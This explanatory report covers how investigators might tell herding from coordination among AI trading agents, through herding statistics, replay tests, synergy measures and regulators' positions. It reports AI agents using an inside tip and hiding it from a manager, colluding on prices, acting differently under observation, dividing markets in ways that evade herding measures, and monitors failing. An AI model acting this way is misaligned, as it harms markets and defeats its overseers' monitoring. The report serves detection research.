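Half of all trades are purchases, so p is 0.5. When two agents trade a stock on the same side, the share of buyers differs from p by 0.5. Subtracting the adjustment for chance, which is 0.25, gives an H of 0.25. When only one agent trades a stock, the share of buyers always differs from p by 0.5, so the adjustment is also 0.5 and H is zero.

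The agents that divide the market make as much as a perfect cartel, yet they show no herding and score lower on it than the agents that compete honestly. Leaving out stocks with only one active trader would not help, because that would remove all the data on the agents that divided the market.

Taking turns can have the same effect. If one agent trades all eight stocks this week and the other trades them next week, each week's H is zero. Combining the two weeks' records would give 0.25, if the news still pointed the same way in the second week. The result depends on the length of the reporting period, as it did for human institutions.

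A clean division is unlikely to happen by chance. If each agent picked four of the eight stocks at random, they would pick no stocks in common only about once in 70 attempts. Identical copies may also find it hard to divide a market without communicating, judging by how often they agreed when they were rewarded for differing. But a division can have an innocent cause, such as an operator assigning airlines to one agent and banks to the other.

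Such coordination is not necessarily harmful, either. In the earlier example of two employers whose AI agents screen the same applicants, Ballestero and colleagues assume that half of the applicants are highly productive. If both agents read the same documents, 69 percent of the people each employer hires are highly productive. If one agent reads the CVs and the other reads the cover letters, the figure rises to 73 percent for both employers.

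## Telling the causes apart in a group of AI agents

A pattern in agents' trades is evidence of coordination only if it appears more often when agents coordinate than when they don't. The likelihood ratio, by which Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of coordination, measures how much more often. For a cluster of trades, it is

LR = P(cluster if the agents coordinate) / P(cluster if they do not)

Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of coordination is 1 percent before we observe a cluster, and that coordinating agents cluster 90 percent of the time. If independent agents cluster 5 percent of the time, a cluster is 18 times as likely with coordination as without it, and observing one raises the probability of coordination to about 15 percent. If the agents all run on one model and cluster 60 percent of the time without coordinating, a cluster is only 1.5 times as likely with coordination,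 and the probability rises only to about 1.5 percent. A single cluster would make coordination the likelier explanation only if the agents clustered less than 1 percent of the time without it.

The denominator of the ratio has to cover every cause other than coordination. An investigator who has ruled out a shared news feed still has to allow for shared weights, a shared risk rule and agents that follow one another.

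Repeated clusters are weaker evidence of coordination than they seem. If the same-model agents cluster on ten days out of ten, and the days are independent, the probability of coordination rises to 37 percent. But that assumes the investigator knows that these agents cluster 60 percent of the time without coordinating. If there is a one-in-five chance that the true figure is 90 percent, the same ten clusters raise the probability only to 4.5 percent, because they are mostly evidence that the agents are more alike than the investigator thought.

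Agents that choose different stocks can also show signs of coordination. Two agents choosing at random would divide the eight stocks in the earlier example without overlap only about once in 70 attempts. If coordinating agents did so 90 percent of the time, such a division would be 63 times as likely under coordination as under random choice, and seeing one would raise the probability of coordination from 1 to 39 percent. That probability would be much lower if operators often assigned their agents to different industries, because the agents could then divide the stocks this way without coordinating.

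An investigator can sometimes measure directly how the agents behave without coordinating.

### What each cause predicts

Economists cannot rerun a pension fund manager's past decision with her rivals' trades hidden, so they have had to infer motives from clues such as company size and volatility, which several causes could affect in the same way. With an AI agent, an operator can often restore the input, change one thing and see whether the decision changes.

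The table shows what should happen to clustering in six such tests. Unintentional herding here includes clustering that comes from shared weights.

| Test | Unintentional herding | Informational herding | Reputational herding | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated replay | Stays | Falls | Falls, unless agents can guess the majority's choice | Falls if agents need messages or a view of others' trades; stays if they reason alike |
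| Give agents different inputs in place of a shared one | Falls if the input is the cause; stays if the weights or a common rule are | May stay, because later agents still follow the first | May stay, for the same reason | Stays if agents have agreed on a trade; otherwise could go either way |
| Hide or shuffle others' actions | Stays | Falls if hidden; agents follow the false record if shuffled | Falls if hidden; agents follow the false record if shuffled | Falls if agents react to each other's trades; otherwise stays |
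| Raise the reward for matching | Stays | Stays | Little change if agents care only about how others judge them | Rises |
| Raise the penalty for standing out | Stays | Little change | Rises | May rise, because agents gain more by matching |
| Replace half the group with another model | Falls if the weights are the cause; stays if the input or a rule is | Stays if the new model also follows others | Stays if the new model also avoids standing out | Falls if it relies on copies reasoning alike; may stay if agents can communicate |

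No single test separates all four causes, so an investigator would normally need several. For example, hiding other agents' trades should reduce both informational and reputational herding. Raising the penalty for standing out can then help tell these two apart, because an agent that follows others only for information has no reason to respond to the penalty.

Shuffling the trading record has an advantage over hiding it. An agent that suddenly sees no record may behave differently just because its prompt has changed. If the operator instead fills the record with trades from another day, the prompt looks the same, and an agent that follows others will follow those trades.

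The two tests that change payoffs overlap, since a penalty for standing out is also a reason to match. One way to separate them is to run the penalty test twice, once with the others' trades visible and once with them hidden until everyone has decided. If the penalty changes the agents' behavior only when the trades are visible, the agents are copying to avoid standing out. If it also changes their behavior when the trades are hidden, each agent must be predicting what the others will do, which is coordination.

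Replacing half the group with a second model works best if the operator first replays both models in isolation. Copies of one model tend to agree more than different models do, so agreement should fall somewhat after the replacement. The fall is informative only if it is larger or smaller than the replays predict.

A test result also has a likelihood ratio. Suppose that removing the reward for matching breaks up a cluster 80 percent of the time if the agents were coordinating and 10 percent of the time if they were not. A breakup would then have a likelihood ratio of 8, which would raise a 15 percent probability of coordination to 59 percent, but a 1.5 percent probability to only 11 percent. These rates are invented, and an operator would have to estimate the real ones by running the test on groups of agents whose behavior had a known cause.

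### Replaying twenty agents

Isolated replay is the simplest of the tests. Suppose 18 of 20 agents buy shares in the airline. The operator starts a fresh copy of each agent, gives it the original's input without any view of the other agents, and records what it does. Over many replays of the whole group, an average of 17 of the 20 copies buy.

The live agents therefore produced one more buyer than expected. If each copy buys independently with probability 0.85, 18 or more will buy about 40 percent of the time, so the extra buyer could easily be due to chance. Even twenty purchases would not have been conclusive, because isolated copies would all buy about 4 percent of the time. If coordinating agents all bought in 90 percent of cases, twenty purchases would raise a prior probability of coordination of 1 percent to 19 percent.

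The average alone can mislead, so the operator should also check how often each agent buys. Suppose 17 of the agents buy in every replay and the other three never do. The average is still 17, but no replay produces 18 buyers, so the eighteenth purchase needs an explanation, such as a message or an input missing from the logs.

More events make the test much more sensitive. If replays average 17 buyers in each of 100 separate events, chance would typically move the live average by only about 0.16. A live average of 18 would be strong evidence that something in the market made the agents act more alike than their inputs and weights alone would, but it would not show whether they were copying each other or coordinating.

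Prices complicate the replay because they carry information about other agents' trades. If the first few agents buy at 10:14 and push the price up, an agent that decides thirty seconds later sees the higher price. A replay that includes this price does not fully isolate the agent from the others. The operator could run a second replay with the price from just before the first purchase, and compare the two results to estimate how much the agents reacted to the price change.

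### Coordination that survives isolation

A replay can reproduce all of a group's clustering even when the agents are coordinating. In the matching game where models had to name the same city, every model answered alone, yet many moved towards answers that another model was likely to choose. Fresh copies with the same prompt would do the same, so the live group would cluster no more than the replay. This is because the coordination happens in each agent's own reasoning.

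Changing the reward for matching others can help tell the causes apart. In the simulated investment fund, an agent could have a reason to redeem only because others might. An operator could replay the decision and tell each agent that no one else can redeem. An agent that redeemed to protect itself against the others' redemptions should now stay invested, while one that misjudged the investments should still redeem.

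Removing a reward that was present in the live input is a better test than adding a new one. If agents match more when the operator adds a reward for matching, this shows that they can coordinate, but not that they did so on the day in question.

Rewarding agents for differing can also reveal more than rewarding them for matching, because copies that already agree can't agree much more. The test can still miss coordination, since some models in the matching game barely responded to either reward.

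The wording must otherwise stay the same, since even an instruction to think thoroughly changed how often copies agreed in that game.

### What makes agents hard to rerun

These tests require the original agent and its original inputs, and a firm may have neither. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, the November 2026 survey of research on trading agents, describes several obstacles.

An agent does not always make the same decision when given the same input. *Replayable Financial Agents*, a study that the survey covers, reran agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times. Small models were almost perfectly repeatable but mostly wrong, while the most advanced ones repeated their decisions between 50 and 96 percent of the time. This inconsistency is a serious problem for an auditor trying to reproduce a particular trade. It matters less for isolated replay, which only requires estimating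 how often an agent makes each choice. A hundred runs would estimate an 85 percent rate to within about seven percentage points, and about 1,300 runs would estimate it to within two.

More runs do not help if the model has changed. Developers update the models they host, sometimes without notice, so a copy started in December may not have the same weights as the agents that traded in September. A newer model may also have been trained on data that shows what happened next. According to the survey, researchers found that models could recall exact index levels and returns from before the end of their training data, and that telling them to ignore it did not work. If the airline's shares rose after September, twenty copies of a newer model might all buy because their training data included the rise. The replay would then exaggerate how much the original agents agreed independently, which could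 hide real coordination.

Missing logs are a more basic problem. According to the survey, a reviewer reconstructing a trade needs the time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, the link between the order and its purpose, the model version and settings, and any human intervention. None of the studies in the survey recorded more than three of these five items. A test for herding also needs a record of what each agent could see of the others.

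Existing rules may not fill this gap. US brokers must keep electronic records in a form that prevents or reveals changes, but this requirement covers the firm's books, not an agent's internal records. The EU's AI Act requires operators of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but it does not list algorithmic trading as a high-risk use. According to the survey, neither the US rules nor the AI Act settles whether firms must keep prompts, retrieved documents and records of changes to an agent's memory.

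A replay can mislead the operator if it omits the agent's memory or if it restores all of it. Suppose an agent reads a false headline about the airline on Monday, notes that the company's prospects are good, and buys on Friday. If the operator replays Friday's decision without the note, the copy may not buy, and the operator could mistake the difference for the influence of other agents. But if the agent also noted on Wednesday that other agents were buying, restoring the whole memory brings their influence back into a replay that is supposed to exclude it. The operator would have to run the decision once with the full memory and once with only the notes about other agents removed. Even this can fail if the remaining notes reflect what the agent learned from other agents.

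Asking an agent why it traded cannot replace rerunning it. In an experiment that the survey describes, GPT-4 acted as a trader and received an inside tip, which it used in most runs and usually hid from its manager. In a study of pricing agents, the model that colluded most stated openly that it wanted to cooperate. The model whose stated reasoning best matched its decisions still kept prices above the competitive level, which a reader looking only for dishonest reasoning would have missed.

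Automated monitors also have weaknesses. In another simulation, language models monitoring for misconduct relied partly on names that revealed each agent's role. Removing the names lowered the monitors' F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, by 8 to 18 points.

Agents may also behave differently during an investigation. The survey cites a simulated auction in which regulatory oversight reduced collusion between sellers, while pressure from an authority figure increased it. A replay should therefore resemble the original situation as closely as possible, with no mention that it is a test.

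### Looking for coordination in the record

When a rerun is impossible, investigators have to infer the cause from the agents' actions. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) develops a test for this, using a guessing game in which agents have to act differently from one another to succeed.

Each agent in a group proposes a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, do not know how many others there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Suppose ten agents have a target of 243. If they all guess 25, the total is 250, which is too high. If they all then guess 24, the total is 240, which is too low. They can never succeed by all guessing the same number, because the total would be a multiple of ten. They could succeed if seven guessed 24 and three guessed 25.

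Riedl's main test looks for synergy, which is information that agents' actions provide together but not separately. It uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If V is the group's error in one round, V′ its error in the next, and Xₖ agent k's guess relative to an equal share of the target, the score is

S = I(V; V′) − [I(X₁; V′) + I(X₂; V′) + … + I(Xₙ; V′)]

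where I is the mutual information between two quantities. A positive score means that the group's total predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions can explain.

For example, suppose two agents each guess high or low at random, and the next result depends only on whether their guesses matched. Neither guess alone helps predict the result, but the total predicts it exactly because it shows whether the guesses matched. The score is 1 bit, the information in one yes-or-no answer. A group of identical agents can have a negative score, because the formula subtracts the same information once for each agent. The test is therefore better suited to complementary actions, which the LSV measure can miss, than to clusters.

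Riedl then compared the real scores with scores from shuffled records. One shuffle mixed up which agent had made which guess. The other shifted each agent's guesses in time, which kept that agent's own pattern but broke its alignment with the others.

The main experiment used 600 groups of ten agents running on GPT-4.1. A third of the groups received only the rules. In another third, each agent also had a persona, with a name, an occupation and personality traits. Agents in the remaining groups had personas and an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

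Riedl found synergy under all three prompts, including the one that gave only the rules, so a positive score does not show that agents were thinking about each other. A separate measure, how well the guesses of any three agents together predict the group's next error, distinguished the prompts better. It was close to zero in the first two conditions and clearly positive when agents were told to think about the others. Because the conditions differed only in their prompts, this is good evidence that the instruction changed how the agents acted together, though it did not make the groups significantly more successful.

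The test would be much less useful to an investigator with a single group of agents. Only about 3.5 percent of the groups had a p-value below 0.05 on the main test, fewer than the 5 percent expected by chance. The evidence for synergy became strong only when Riedl combined the results of many groups.

The time shift also removes similarities that don't come from coordination. If twenty traders react to a headline at 10:13, moving each one's trades to a different time removes their common reaction to the news as well as any effect of contact between them. Riedl partly addressed this by comparing the groups with baselines in which agents did not coordinate, and the findings held. In a real market, an investigator would need a comparable baseline for every piece of news the agents shared. The investigator would also have to identify what the agents were trying to achieve together, since Riedl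 could calculate each group's error only because the target was known.

Riedl also acknowledges that all the results come from one game, and that some of the measures compare only pairs of agents, so they can miss patterns that involve more of the group. Mutual information is also hard to estimate from short records, and the estimates tend to be too high, so Riedl sorted the guesses into two categories and applied corrections.

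Repeating the experiment with four other models gave similar evidence of synergy for three of them. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly kept swinging between totals that were too high and too low. Some Qwen3 agents got stuck in endless reasoning as they tried to reconcile their own strategy with the group's feedback.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses Riedl's work to argue for such tests, because researchers often credit a group's success to emergence without checking for it. The standard is sensible for research, but a positive score alone would not justify accusing agents of collusion.

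### What supervisors can see now

A supervisor who wanted to apply these tests to real markets would have little evidence to start from. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* points out that one firm's records cannot show whether agents at different firms are herding or colluding. The survey found no study that recorded coordination across firms in a live market, and measurements of herding in live trading are also lacking. Almost all records of messages between agents come from simulations or from teams of agents within one firm.

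The survey suggests starting with public contests in which agents trade cryptocurrency, because anyone can check the trades on a blockchain. Researchers could measure herding and the correlation between agents' positions without relying on the agents' own reports. These measurements would show how strongly the agents cluster, but researchers would also need the agents' inputs and model versions to find out why.

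The Bank of England has stated its concern about herding several times in 2026. In April, Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, replied to criticism from Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Breeden wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but that risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". Breeden added that the Bank was working on simulations to find out when trading agents might herd and make a crisis worse.

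In her June speech, Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide controls that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Such controls could contain the damage from a cluster whatever its cause, but they would not help a regulator decide whether to accuse anyone of collusion.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) comes closest to addressing the problem of evidence. In it, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee asks whether regulators have the "visibility, indicators, and intervention mechanisms" to monitor and contain agents' collective behavior. Bank staff were studying agentic trading in more detail when the report came out.

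Kohli's fragility index is one possible indicator of the risk of falling prices. It combines agents' total net trading with volatility and price impact, and a supervisor can use it without knowing why the agents are selling. An indicator of coordination would need far more detail about each agent.

The simulation work includes Project Logos, which the Bank runs with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization owned by central banks. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the researchers will compare portfolio managers that run on language models with managers that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. They also aim to test interventions. A simulated market suits this work because the researchers can control every input and rerun every agent. To separate coordination from similarity, they would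 also have to vary what agents gain by matching each other's decisions.

Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that AI trading agents could collude as well as amplify volatility (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

Most firms still keep agents under fairly close control. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK financial markets. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80 percent used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46 percent had agents that could act within set limits, and only 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover financial services in general, so they do not show how many of the agents trade.

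Limited autonomy gives firms time to start keeping the necessary records, but it adds another possible cause of clustering. If people approve the trades, twenty agents may recommend different trades and their users may all approve only the sales. So a supervisor would need to know what each agent recommended as well as which trades went through.
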